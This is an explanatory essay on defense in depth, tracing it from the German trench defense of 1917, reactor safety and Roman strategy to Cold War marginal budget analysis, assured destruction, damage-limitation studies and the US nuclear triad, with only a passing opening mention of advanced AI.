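# Defense in depth in military strategy and in national security against advanced AI

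## What defense in depth means

Defense in depth means relying on several successive or different defenses, so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome. The term comes from land warfare, where it means spreading troops over kilometers of ground instead of packing them into a single line. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactor safety. Writers on national security have extended it to how a state divides its money among nuclear weapons, intelligence and early warning, conventional forces, and protected command posts. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety now apply it to advanced AI, whether a state uses the system as a weapon, criminals steal it, or it acts outside its operators' control.

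Defense in depth has its most exact meaning on the battlefield, where a defender gives up ground on purpose. As the attackers advance, they lose men, spread out, and lose touch with their artillery and headquarters. The defender then counterattacks with troops held in reserve.

### The German defense of 1916–17

The German army on the Western Front worked out the method in detail because it was running short of men. Until August 1916 its chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, insisted that troops hold the foremost trench. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) describes how commanders at the Somme therefore crowded soldiers into the front line, well within range of British guns that fired more than 1.6 million shells in the opening bombardment and assault. Germany could not win by trading casualties on those terms. Falkenhayn lost his post, and Erich Ludendorff, who now ran the war in practice,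 had his staff collect reports from the front and study captured papers. One of these, a French document of 1915, already described thin outposts with scattered strongpoints and sheltered reserves behind them. On 1 December 1916 the supreme command issued new regulations, under which the defender's aim was to make the attackers exhaust themselves while saving German strength, rather than to hold ground for its own sake.

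The new position had three zones. A thinly held outpost zone, 500 to 1,000 meters deep, gave warning and disrupted the first rush. The battle zone extended 1,500 to 3,000 meters back from the main trench line. Machine gunners there fired into the attackers from the side from small strongpoints, many of them behind the crest of a hill, out of sight of Allied observers. The reserves waited in the rearward zone. Stachelbeck (2017), in *"Lessons learned" in WWI*, puts the full depth of the defended area at up to ten kilometers, compared with one or two before.

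The defense relied heavily on distance. An attacking army's heavy guns moved slowly over ground they had wrecked, and its field telephones depended on wire, so every kilometer of advance took the infantry further from the shells and orders it needed and closer to fresh German troops. The counterattack forces also grew with distance, from squads among the outposts to companies in the battle zone, a reserve battalion from each regiment behind them, and, in threatened sectors, whole counterattack divisions in the rear. Speed mattered more than size, because a counterattack worked best before the attackers had reorganized. The supreme command therefore forbade officers to waste time asking higher headquarters for permission, and it gave the battalion commander on the spot control of any reinforcements that reached his sector, whatever the rank of the officer who brought them.

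The battles of 1917 support the doctrine, beginning with one in which the Germans had not yet applied it. On 9 April, near Arras, British and Canadian troops broke into the German lines on an 18-kilometer front and advanced about six kilometers. Stachelbeck attributes this to the German command's failure to carry out its own regulations. The defenders of Vimy Ridge were massed in the forward lines, the reserves were much too far back, and many batteries had no ammunition that morning. Ludendorff sent Fritz von Lossberg, a staff officer, to repair the damage, and within days Lossberg had rearranged the sector in depth. When the British attacked again on 14 April, according to Lupfer, the lead units in one corps sector lost two-thirds of their strength and after two and a half hours were back where they had started. A much larger French offensive began on 16 April and collapsed with losses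 heavy enough to set off mutinies.

The German army may have adopted the new defense less smoothly than this suggests. Stachelbeck warns that Lupfer relied on few sources, mainly memoirs by officers with reputations to protect. Stachelbeck, who draws on German military archives, writes more about the generals who saw any withdrawal as defeat and whose allies complained of a "withdrawal bacillus" in the army. But he too considers the new defense one of the key reasons for the Allied failures that spring.

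By October 1917 the British had found a partial answer, which was to attack in short steps and stop before they went deep enough to trigger the larger German counterattacks. The Germans responded by putting more men into the forward lines, but they suffered more casualties as a result and went back to holding those lines thinly. An opponent who studies a layered defense can sometimes choose to face only some of its layers.

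### From the frontier to the budget

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, applied the phrase to ancient Rome in *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976). He argued that after the crises of the third century, Rome stopped trying to halt invaders at the frontier and let them into its provinces, where fortified places slowed and channeled them until a mobile field army arrived. He thought the older forward defense was better for the people who lived behind it, but too expensive to maintain. Most historians of Rome reject this account. Kagan's *Redefining Roman Grand Strategy* (2006) reviews their objections, including that emperors also fought for conquest and glory, that the army spent much of its effort policing the provinces, and that no uniform system of defense covered the whole empire. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review found the debate still in stalemate 45 years after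 Luttwak's book appeared.

Whatever the worth of his thesis as Roman history, Luttwak presented defense in depth as what a state adopts when it can no longer afford to be strong everywhere along its border. Kagan defines grand strategy as the allocation of a state's resources to meet its major objectives. Once depth is treated as a matter of allocation, it is easy to call a whole budget "defense in depth".

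Reactor engineers supplied another part of the modern meaning. Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the commission's use of the term to the Manhattan Project and worries about its plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The NRC (2016) cites a 1957 Atomic Energy Commission report as an early statement of the idea. The report argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if "two additional lines of defense were also breached". Reactor designers have no ground to yield and no enemy to counterattack, so their version keeps only the principle from trench warfare of not relying on a single barrier. Later writers apply this narrower idea to national budgets.

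Defense planners have used the term more narrowly. The US Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy* (2005) set out an "active, layered approach" to defending the nation. The department's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2006) listed "defending the homeland in depth" as one of four priority areas, alongside defeating terrorist networks, influencing countries at strategic crossroads and keeping weapons of mass destruction out of hostile hands.

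The meaning of defense in depth has shifted somewhat since 1917. The Atlantic Council's *A US strategy to win the next conflict* (2025) describes the traditional layered approach to homeland defense as sending forces abroad to deal with threats before they reach the United States. In Luttwak's terms, this is forward defense, which he contrasted with defense in depth.

So the budget sense belongs mainly to later writers. The claim that a state with limited money does best to split it among deterrent forces, warning, conventional forces and bunkers, and that this is what defense in depth means, is an interpretation that outsiders have placed on defense spending, including at least one essayist looking for lessons about AI. Governments did divide their money in this way. But a label applied afterwards is no evidence of why they did so. (The German army's case is similar on a smaller scale: its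 regulations gave the defense of 1917 no specific name, and "elastic defense-in-depth" is Lupfer's description.)

### Four ideas under one name

Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people had not always used or defined "defense in depth" consistently, even in reactor safety, where the term has official standing. The glossary entry in the NRC's *Defense-in-depth* calls for "independent and redundant" layers and diverse safety functions within two sentences. When applied to national defense, the term conflates four ideas, and spending improves defense differently under each.

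Successive layers are defenses that an attack must pass one after another, any one of which may stop it. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is the product of their failure rates. Take three layers that each fail 20 percent of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Only 0.8 percent of attacks pass all three layers. The approach is attractive because three mediocre defenses together stop as many attacks as one that is better than 99 percent reliable, which may be far harder to build. But this result holds only if the layers fail independently, and a single event that disables all three would leave the defender with no protection.

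Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. On the Western Front, a bombardment might kill hundreds of defenders, but a few surviving machine gun nests could stop the infantry that followed. The attackers had to silence nearly all of the nests, though in no particular order. The same multiplication applies, because the job goes undone only if every means of doing it fails.

Diversification is spreading resources over means that fail for different reasons. A headquarters with ten identical radios has plenty of redundancy, but one design fault or one jammer could silence them all. If it has a radio, a buried cable and a motorcycle courier, no single fault is likely to cut it off. It then has to maintain three kinds of equipment and provide three kinds of training, but it gains some of the independence that the formula for layers requires.

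The fourth idea, the necessary chain, works in the opposite direction. It is a set of parts that must all work for the whole to work, so the probabilities of success multiply. With three parts that each work 80 percent of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

All three work together only 51 percent of the time. Each part is as reliable as each layer in the first example, and the two systems differ only in how their parts depend on one another.

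| Number of parts | Attacks that pass independent layers, each failing 20% of the time | Chance that a chain works, each part working 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 41% |

The German counterattack was a chain of this kind inside a layered defense. It needed reserves close enough to arrive in time and guns with shells to support them. On 9 April 1917 both were missing in much of the Arras sector, so the divisions in the rear, however good they were, could do little for the men on the ridge.

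### Deterrence as a chain

In nuclear strategy, deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing its leaders that they would lose more than they could gain. US Strategic Command is responsible for deterring strategic attacks. One of its former heads, Admiral Charles Richard, holds that every other American military plan assumes deterrence will work, according to *Improving Strategic Deterrence* in *per Concordiam*.

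A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens the exchange. Strategists worry most about a first strike aimed at the victim's own nuclear weapons, to destroy them before they can be used. A second strike is the victim's nuclear retaliation, and the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. This capability makes the threat of retaliation believable, because an opponent who could disarm a country with a first strike would have little to fear from it. The United States divides its nuclear forces among land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers, an arrangement known as the triad.

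The triad gives a country redundancy, because it has three ways to deliver the same retaliation, and diversification, because an attacker needs a different method to defeat each. But retaliation also depends on people and equipment outside the triad. The surviving weapons are useful only if someone learns that an attack is under way or has happened, and someone with the authority to respond is alive and able to send an order.

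Suppose, purely for illustration, that each leg of the triad has an 80 percent chance of surviving and working, that the legs fail independently, and that any one of them is enough. The chance that at least one leg is available is then 99.2 percent. Suppose also that warning and command each work 80 percent of the time and that retaliation needs both. The chance that the country can retaliate is:

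0.992 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.635

The overall chance is about 63 percent, and adding a fourth or fifth leg could not raise it above 64 percent. Improving the reliability of command from 80 to 90 percent would raise it to 71 percent. If the country neglected warning until it worked only 20 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 16 percent even with every missile, submarine and bomber still in place, and most of the money spent on them would be wasted.

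This picture is only partly true of nuclear forces, because not every weapon needs every link in the chain. Bombers on the ground must have early warning so they can take off before incoming missiles arrive. A submarine hidden at sea does not need early warning, because it can survive the attack and fire later, but it still needs to receive a valid order. Conventional forces mostly do not depend on the chain. An army can hold a border even if the missile-warning system is not working.

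## Dividing a limited budget by what the next dollar buys

A country that neglects warning wastes much of what it spends on missiles, but it still has to decide how much to spend on warning. In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began to treat such decisions as ordinary problems of economics. *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (Hitch and McKean, 1960) analyzed how a government could use its defense resources most efficiently. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, and a new Systems Analysis office applied the same reasoning to particular weapons.

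Their rule was to keep moving money from programs where the next dollar buys less to programs where it buys more, until it buys the same result in every program. A program's marginal return is what the next dollar adds to the result.

### A small example

Suppose a government has five units of money to divide between programs A and B, and each further unit spent on a program saves fewer lives than the one before:

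| Unit of money | Lives saved by A (thousands) | Lives saved by B (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | – |

The five best purchases in the table save 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the government should put three units into A and two into B, which saves 36. Putting all five into A saves only 30, even though A saves more than B at every step. Moving a unit either way would save less, because a move from B to A loses 5 and gains 4, and a move from A to B loses 6 and gains 3.

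The rule can mean spending the whole budget on one defense. A government with only two units should spend both on A, because A's second unit still saves more than B's first. B becomes worth buying only when A's next unit would save less than B's first. So a poor country may be right to concentrate on one defense even when a richer country should buy several, and a tight budget is not by itself a reason to add layers.

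*Economics of Defense*, an encyclopedia article that draws on Hitch and McKean, contrasts this rule with how officials often set budgets. Some rank items by priority, which doesn't settle how much each should get. In the example, A would always rank first, yet B should receive two-fifths of the money. Others look for the highest ratio of gains to costs. A single unit spent on A saves 10 thousand lives, while five units spent well save an average of 7.2 thousand each, so an official who wanted the best ratio would stop after one unit and give up the other 26 thousand lives.

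McNamara's Pentagon introduced program budgeting in 1961 to make such comparisons easier. Officials grouped costs by purpose, such as nuclear retaliation, instead of by what the services bought, such as personnel and transportation. They could then compare the Navy's submarine missiles and the Air Force's land-based missiles as two ways of doing the same job.

### How much retaliation is enough

The best-known use of this reasoning was assured destruction, the 1960s US planning standard for how much damage retaliation must be certain to inflict. Officials set it at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the estimates behind it, which former Systems Analysis officials Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith published in 1971. The estimates express retaliation in one-megaton equivalents, a unit that counts warheads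 of different sizes by the area they can devastate.

| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first hundred warheads would destroy 59 percent of industry, and the second hundred would destroy another 13 percentage points. Enthoven and Smith concluded that beyond this level, further spending would bring sharply diminishing returns.

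A Pentagon study from the same decade, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces of the U.S. and USSR* (1964), contains a longer version of the curve. It assumes that the Soviet population of 1970 has full fallout shelters and that military targets are attacked separately. Killing 10 percent of the population would then take 50 megatons delivered against cities, killing 20 percent would take 325, 30 percent 790, 40 percent 1,625, and 50 percent about 5,500. Going from 40 to 50 percent therefore took nearly 3,900 megatons, compared with 50 for the first 10 percent. The study projects that over 40 percent of Soviet citizens would still live in the countryside in 1970, and once the big cities were destroyed, each further warhead would have to hit a smaller town.

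A curve like this shows where additional warheads stop adding much, but not how many deaths would deter the Soviet leadership. Enthoven and Smith did not claim that it did. They described the standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

### Six ways to limit damage

The 1964 study was meant mainly to examine the opposite problem, damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a nuclear attack does to one's own country. That March, the deputy secretary of defense had told the Army, Navy, Air Force and Office of Civil Defense to study the defenses each knew best. He wanted to know how best to divide any given sum among those defenses. Harold Brown, the director of defense research and engineering, was to summarize the results and had already put Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, to work on the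 problem.

The analysts compared six means of defense that the United States might have in the 1970s:

- shelters for civilians
- missiles to shoot down incoming warheads near cities
- antiaircraft missiles near cities
- fighter aircraft to intercept bombers farther out
- ships, aircraft and submarines to hunt Soviet missile submarines
- US offensive missiles to destroy Soviet weapons before launch.

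These defenses do quite different things, so the analysts needed a common measure. They chose the marginal cost of negating one more kilopound, or thousand pounds, of payload that a Soviet missile could reliably deliver. The weight of a payload may seem an odd measure of danger, but there is a reason for it. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, *Y*, so the damaged area grows with the square of that. For *n* warheads:

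area damaged ∝ *n* × *Y*^(2/3)

The total weight of the warheads follows roughly the same formula for yields above 100 kilotons. A kilopound of warheads therefore does about the same damage whether the attacker uses one large warhead or several small ones. The analysts could also convert bomber loads into kilopounds.

Fallout shelters were the first purchase. For $5.2 billion the country could build 240 million spaces, more than one for every American, and save between 20 and 30 percent of the population in a wide range of attacks, or roughly four to six percentage points per billion dollars. Further spending on shelters would save far fewer people per dollar. Extending blast shelters from 23 cities to 100 would cost about $12 billion and save another 4 or 5 percent of the population, or around 0.4 points per billion.

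Missile defense came out between the two. Against an attack on cities by 400 Soviet missiles, $25 billion spent on terminal defenses (the missile and antiaircraft batteries near cities) raised the share of Americans surviving from about 52 to 77 percent, an average of one point per billion. But the cost of negating each additional kilopound depended heavily on how many people the government wanted to save:

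| US population surviving | Cost of negating one more kilopound with terminal defenses |
|---|---|
| 50% | $3.6 million |
| 60% | $6.7 million |
| 70% | $9.5 million |
| 80% | $20 million |
| 85% | $33 million |
| 90% | $67 million |

Part of the reason is that the planners defended the most valuable cities first.

For the offensive missiles, the analysts could derive the diminishing returns directly. Suppose a US warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a Soviet missile in its silo. A second warhead aimed at the same silo matters only in the 10 percent of cases where the first one fails, so it adds 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percentage points. It costs as much as the first but destroys a tenth as much, so each kilopound it destroys costs ten times as much. This assumes that nobody can check the result of the first shot before firing the second. In most comparisons, only the first warhead per silo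 was a good buy. Returns diminish more slowly with less accurate weapons. With the 60 percent kill chance that the analysts assumed for current missiles, a second warhead adds 24 percentage points and costs two and a half times as much per kilopound destroyed.

An attacker could have sent bombers against a city that had missile defenses but no antiaircraft missiles, and the money spent on stopping missiles would have protected nobody. The analysts therefore treated missile and bomber defense as, in effect, a single program. Wherever they placed missile defenses, they added enough antiaircraft batteries that a bomber never had a better chance against the city than a missile did. These batteries cost about 20 percent as much as the missile defense. The analysts also spread older antiaircraft missiles thinly across the rest of the 213 cities, so that a single bomber could not fly from one to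 the next dropping a bomb on each.

### The best split, and what happened when one force failed

The analysts' standard opponent had spent $37 billion on land-based missiles, 100 missile submarines and a force of advanced bombers. Against this force, the United States needed about $31 billion to keep 70 percent of its population alive and $52 billion to keep 85 percent alive. These sums included five years of operating costs.

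Fallout shelters always received $5.2 billion. Offensive missiles received between 20 and 30 percent of the total, and missile defense usually received between $6 billion and $16 billion. Defenses against bombers received about a fifth as much as all the defenses against missiles combined. Spending on defense against submarines stayed near $2 billion until the target survival rate rose above 75 percent, then jumped to about $15 billion, with most of the increase taken from missile defense.

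These figures are less precise than they look. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering called a defense "balanced" when another dollar would bring the same return wherever it was spent, but the analysts found many divisions that were nearly as good as the best one. In one case, the cheapest defense against bombers cost $5.6 billion, with 59 percent going to antiaircraft missiles and 41 percent to interceptors. Antiaircraft missiles alone would have done the same job for $6.3 billion, and interceptors alone for $6.8 billion. If either system cost 50 percent more than expected, the best choice was to buy only the other, but the total cost of the job changed by less than 20 percent. Planners could therefore shift a good deal of money between the systems to guard against a bad estimate without adding much to the total cost.

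The analysts then took the best split and assumed that one force at a time did not work at all.

| Force that fails | Loss in share of population surviving |
|---|---|
| Interceptor aircraft | Up to 5 points |
| Antisubmarine forces | Up to 4 points with a total budget below $36 billion, about 15 points above it |
| Missile defenses and antiaircraft missiles at cities | 4 to 20 points with a total budget up to $36 billion, about 15 points above it |
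| Offensive missiles | About 10 points at lower budgets, about 15 at higher ones |

This is about as close as the planners of the period came to testing defense in depth with numbers. Encouragingly, no single failure removed the program's whole benefit. But 15 percentage points of the expected population of 210 million is more than 30 million people, and the analysts let only one force fail at a time. The loss from a failure also depended on how much the country had invested in that force. The failure of antisubmarine forces was a minor risk until the optimal plan put $15 billion into them.

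The last row of the table also describes a Soviet first strike on American cities. US missiles aimed at silos achieve nothing if the silos are already empty. A defense designed for that case would include no offensive missiles for damage limitation, and it would save 5 to 12 percent more of the population than the standard design if the Soviet Union struck first. If the United States struck first, it would save about 14 percent less. Planners cannot use the equal-return rule to choose between the two designs, because they must first decide which war to prepare for.

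### The cost-exchange ratio and the decisions that followed

An opponent can respond to a defense by building more weapons. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to offset one dollar of the attacker's spending. Over the range of Soviet forces in the 1964 study, the United States had to spend $0.75 to $1.50 for each Soviet dollar to keep 70 percent of its population alive, and $1.20 to $2.20 to keep 85 percent alive. The ratio depended on the mix of Soviet weapons but changed little with the size of the attack, so doubling the Soviet force roughly doubled what the United States had to spend.

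The Soviet Union was worse off as a defender. If each country spent 1.5 times as much on limiting damage as the other spent on causing it, about 84 percent of Americans would survive, but only 57 percent of Soviet citizens would. Much of this gap came from forces the United States had already paid for and from its ability to hunt submarines. When the analysts removed the antisubmarine forces and priced everything as new, survival changed to 78 percent for Americans and 67 percent for Soviet citizens.

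The study's summary was fairly hopeful, concluding that the United States could "within reasonable costs" keep a significant potential to limit damage. The introduction to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), gives a much bleaker account of his work for Brown. In that account, the main finding was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in damage limitation with a larger attack that cost less, and this insight led US policy to prioritize a secure second strike over limiting damage.

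The two accounts are easier to reconcile when the survival percentages are converted into deaths. At 70 percent survival, defense and offense cost about the same, but 63 million Americans die. At 85 percent survival, more than 31 million die, and offense costs less than defense. Whether damage limitation was affordable depended on how many deaths officials would accept and still call the result a success. According to Enthoven and Smith, the Systems Analysis office later found that deaths on both sides would be very high whether the United States had no missile defense, defended 25 cities or defended about 52.

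The government did not follow the optimal plan. McNamara resisted a heavy missile defense against the Soviet Union, which fits the cost-exchange ratios, and in 1967 he announced a light one directed mainly at China. Congress never funded a national fallout shelter program on the scale that the analysts had costed. That decision is harder to reconcile with the rule, since shelters had by far the highest return of anything in the study and the federal share of the cost was only $2.9 billion. It is a problem for the view that careful marginal analysis produced Cold War budgets.

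### Programs that cost a lot to start

The rule works reliably when each dollar buys a little less than the one before. Many defense programs don't fit that pattern, because they require large sums for research, radars or bases before they protect anyone. The small example could include a program C whose first two units save nobody, whose third saves 30 people and whose later units save almost nobody. A planner who allocated money one unit at a time would never start C. But three units in C and two in A would save 48 people, compared with 36 for the best mix of A and B.

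The analysts ran into this problem twice. Terminal defenses cost about $4 billion before any were deployed. When the goal was to save only half the population, $6 billion went to missile defense under the equal-return rule, but the total cost was $2 billion lower with no missile defense. Antisubmarine warfare needed a network of underwater listening devices, and each extension of the network cost a large sum before it brought any benefit, so the best allocation jumped from $2 billion to $15 billion instead of rising steadily.

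Planners can avoid this problem by comparing the total costs of several complete plans, as the analysts did. This takes more work than comparing what the last dollar buys in each program, and it weakens the case for spreading money across all of them. A government that buys half of an air-defense network, half of a bunker system and half of a missile defense may have paid the startup costs of all three and received very little protection.

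### Results with no common unit

The analysts in the 1964 study could rank all six programs because each could save American lives. But a defense budget also has to serve other purposes. *Economics of Defense* gives the example of a country that can buy some ability to shoot down missiles and some ability to retaliate. Analysts can work out which combinations a given budget will buy, but nobody has "price tags" for a unit of either, so there is no way to prove that one efficient combination is more valuable than another. In *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, McGuire (1967) described the division of the strategic budget between offensive and defensive forces as the foremost problem defense leaders would face.

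The 1964 study avoided the difficulty by not examining how useful antisubmarine forces would be in a limited war, though it acknowledged that this might matter. It also left early warning and command out of its six means, but its calculations assumed some warning, since half the interceptors had to take off before the attack destroyed their bases.

Planners can compare warning and command with weapons by measuring how much each raises the chance of retaliating. In the earlier example, better command raised that chance far more than a fourth triad leg did, because the marginal return on each part of a chain depends on all the others. If a point of reliability costs the same everywhere in a chain, the next dollar should go to the least reliable part. The equal-return rule still applies, but planners have to measure each program's effect on the whole chain. A Navy office that counts surviving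 submarines and an Air Force office that counts detected missiles will not find the best way to divide the budget by working separately.

Such calculations help most when the choice is narrow. *Economics of Defense* rates them as more useful for choosing a mix of submarine and land-based missiles than for setting the size of the defense budget. For large divisions of money, such as between nuclear and conventional forces, officials still have to decide what each is worth.

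### Was assured destruction chosen to restrain the Air Force?

Critics have charged that McNamara adopted the assured-destruction standard mainly to hold down Air Force requests for missiles and bombers, rather than as a theory of deterrence. Enthoven and Smith's description of the standard as a judgment is consistent with this charge, and so is the size of the planned US force. The 1964 analysts estimated that this force would bring about 2,700 kilopounds of payload to the edge of Soviet defenses. At their average of 0.73 kilopounds per one-megaton warhead, 200 warheads would weigh less than 150 kilopounds. Soviet defenses would have stopped some of the attack, and planners also wanted to strike military targets. Even so, the standard can hardly have determined the size of the force, and it was more useful as a reason to refuse additions.

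This does not prove what McNamara intended. The analysts' figures did show diminishing returns, and a secretary who believed them would have refused more missiles anyway. Kent recalls that the Air Force's share of the defense budget approached 50 percent in 1959 and never exceeded 39 percent after 1965, but by then the Vietnam War was also drawing money toward the ground forces.

Air Force officers used numbers in the same way. In the mid-to-late 1960s, analysts from McNamara's office criticized the war plan drawn up at the bomber and missile command's headquarters in Omaha, calling it "ridiculous" to aim 200 warheads at 40 suspected missile-defense sites near Tallinn. The Air Force chief of staff told Kent to show that the critics were wrong. Kent assumed that the attack used 1,000 warheads and that each site had 15 interceptors, which hit 80 percent of the time. With no warheads aimed at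 the sites, 520 would get through to other targets. Aiming one at each site raised this to 602, two to 654, three to 684 and four to 696. A fifth lowered it slightly, to 694. By the test of what the next warhead added, the plan's five warheads per site were about right.

However, US intelligence had estimated that the interceptors might be 20 to 80 percent effective, and Kent used the worst case, 80 percent. If the same calculation uses 20 percent, the best number is one warhead per site, not four or five. Kent reasonably argued that a plan should hold up in bad conditions. But his answer came mostly from the 80 percent assumption, which he chose after he had received his instructions.

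### The US nuclear budget for 2025–2034

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that US plans for nuclear forces would cost $817 billion over 2025–2034, plus $129 billion if costs grow as they have in the past.

| Category | Cost, 2025–2034 (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Strategic forces and their warheads | 454 |
| – Missile submarines | 228 |
| – Land-based missiles | 140 |
| – Bombers | 65 |
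| – Other | 21 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 154 |
| – Early warning | 78 |
| – Communications | 41 |
| – Command and control | 35 |
| Weapons laboratories and production | 193 |
| Shorter-range nuclear forces | 15 |
| Total before cost growth | 817 |

(Figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Nuclear forces account for 8.4 percent of planned national defense spending over the decade. Their share was 3.9 percent in 2014, when most of the replacement programs were still being planned, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to peak at 9.1 percent in 2031. The estimate for land-based missiles is probably low, because it leaves out a large cost increase that a review of the new Sentinel missile had already identified.

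Under the plans, the government would spend about one dollar on command, communications and warning for every three dollars on strategic forces. That ratio is an average, so it cannot show whether the next billion would do more good if spent on a submarine or a satellite. But the government clearly treats warning as more than a minor addition to the weapons, since early warning alone will cost more over the decade than the bombers.

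## Nuclear forces that survive a first strike

The estimates behind assured destruction counted only the warheads that reached their targets. It was harder to estimate how many would do so after a surprise attack, a problem the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) had raised in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* before McNamara took office. Many Western writers then believed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere thought that only an insane adventurer would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would be very unlikely to reach their targets. Even in ten separate shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. He argued that deterrence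 depends on second-strike capability, and that the size of a force before an attack is a poor guide to it.

### Six obstacles

Wohlstetter listed six obstacles that a retaliating force must clear, and compared the weapons of his day, in service or planned, at each one.

| Obstacle | Wohlstetter's comparison |
|---|---|
| Operating in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms | Bombers kept constantly in the air and missiles driven around on trucks raise the risk of accidents |
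| Surviving the attack | Polaris missile submarines do well; bombers waiting on the ground do badly against missiles fired from the sea |
| Making the decision to retaliate and communicating it | Submarines and airborne bombers do badly, because an enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centers |
| Reaching enemy territory | Most bombers need tankers or overseas bases |
| Getting past air and missile defenses | Small missiles such as Polaris and the land-based Minuteman carry few decoys |
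| Destroying the target despite shelters | Polaris and Minuteman do badly, because their warheads are small and inaccurate |

A weapon has to clear all six, so the obstacles form a necessary chain. Suppose that 80 percent of a country's weapons get past each one:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.262

Only 26 percent of the weapons would destroy their targets. For 80 percent to do so, the country would need a success rate of about 96 percent at every stage.

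The first obstacle doesn't fit this arithmetic well, because it mostly limits how many weapons a country can afford to keep in service. Extra weapons can make up for some of the other obstacles but not all of them. Air defenses shoot down bombers one at a time, so a country that expects to lose three-quarters of its bombers can buy four times as many. But extra weapons don't help if nobody can send the order to use them.

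Adding more bombers was also expensive. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, would cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. If the squadron had no other protection, one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he still estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

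Wohlstetter was too pessimistic when he warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013) recounts that by early 1961 satellite photographs and defectors had shown that the feared Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. US government analysts judged that an American first strike would probably disarm the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter was right about what retaliation requires, but at that point it was the Soviet Union that did not meet those requirements.

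### The case for three kinds of force

The case for diversification is that no weapon in Wohlstetter's comparison was best at overcoming every obstacle. Submarines were hard to find but also hard to reach by radio, and bombers could carry more but were easy to destroy on the ground.

To destroy land-based missiles, an attacker must hit hundreds of hardened silos with accurate warheads. To destroy bombers, it must catch them on their runways or shoot them down later. Submarines are safe from both methods as long as the attacker cannot find them.

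The legs can also protect each other through timing. Suppose a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast reaches a bomber base in 10 minutes, while a missile fired from Russia takes 30 minutes to reach a silo. If the attacker fires both at once, it destroys the bombers first. The United States then has 20 minutes to launch its land-based missiles, with nuclear explosions on its own soil as proof that the attack is real. To land all the warheads together, the attacker must fire the long-range missiles 20 minutes earlier. If US satellites detect that launch, the bombers have most of half an hour to take off. Friedman and colleagues, who want to abolish the triad, accept that this difficulty ensured warning for either the missiles or the bombers.

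That protection is much weaker today. In *Political Objectives, Nuclear Forces, and the Enduring Value*, Michaela Dodge (2025) defends the triad but points out that American bombers no longer stand on alert or carry nuclear weapons from day to day. Half an hour's notice is of little use if the bombers are unarmed. She calls the force "effectively a dyad for day-to-day operations".

Another argument concerns failures that no enemy causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the warheads that counted under the last US-Russian arms treaty in September 2022:

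| Leg | Deployed missiles or bombers | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 396 | 396 |
| Submarine missiles | 220 | 981 |
| Bombers | 43 | 43 |

(The treaty counted one warhead per bomber, although a bomber can carry up to 20 weapons.)

Submarines carried 69 percent of these warheads, all on one type of missile, the Trident D-5. A hidden defect in that missile could disable more than two-thirds of the force at once, and a breakthrough in submarine detection could do similar damage. Neither would affect Montana's silo-based missiles. The Obama administration made this argument in its 2010 nuclear review, which described the triad as a hedge against "potential technical problems or vulnerabilities".

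### How the United States came to have a triad

According to the Congressional Research Service, the three types of weapon exist largely because each military service wanted part of the nuclear arsenal. The Defense Department eventually argued that the weapons' strengths complemented one another.

Friedman and colleagues give more of this history in a study published by the libertarian Cato Institute. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear bombers to hold down total military spending, and between 1954 and 1960 the Air Force's share of the budget rose from 33 to 45 percent. The increase came out of the Army's and Navy's shares. The Navy had lost a bid for a nuclear role in 1949, when the Truman administration chose an Air Force bomber over a new aircraft carrier, and Polaris gave it a second chance to win one.

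Navy leaders developed a doctrine for the submarine called finite deterrence. It held that the country should keep only as many warheads as it needed to be sure it could retaliate after a first strike. This implied that submarines should replace most of the bombers, as Admiral Ruthven Libby argued in a memo to the chief of naval operations, Arleigh Burke. But Burke did not want to fight the Air Force over its role, and said, "We do not propose to take over someone else's function."

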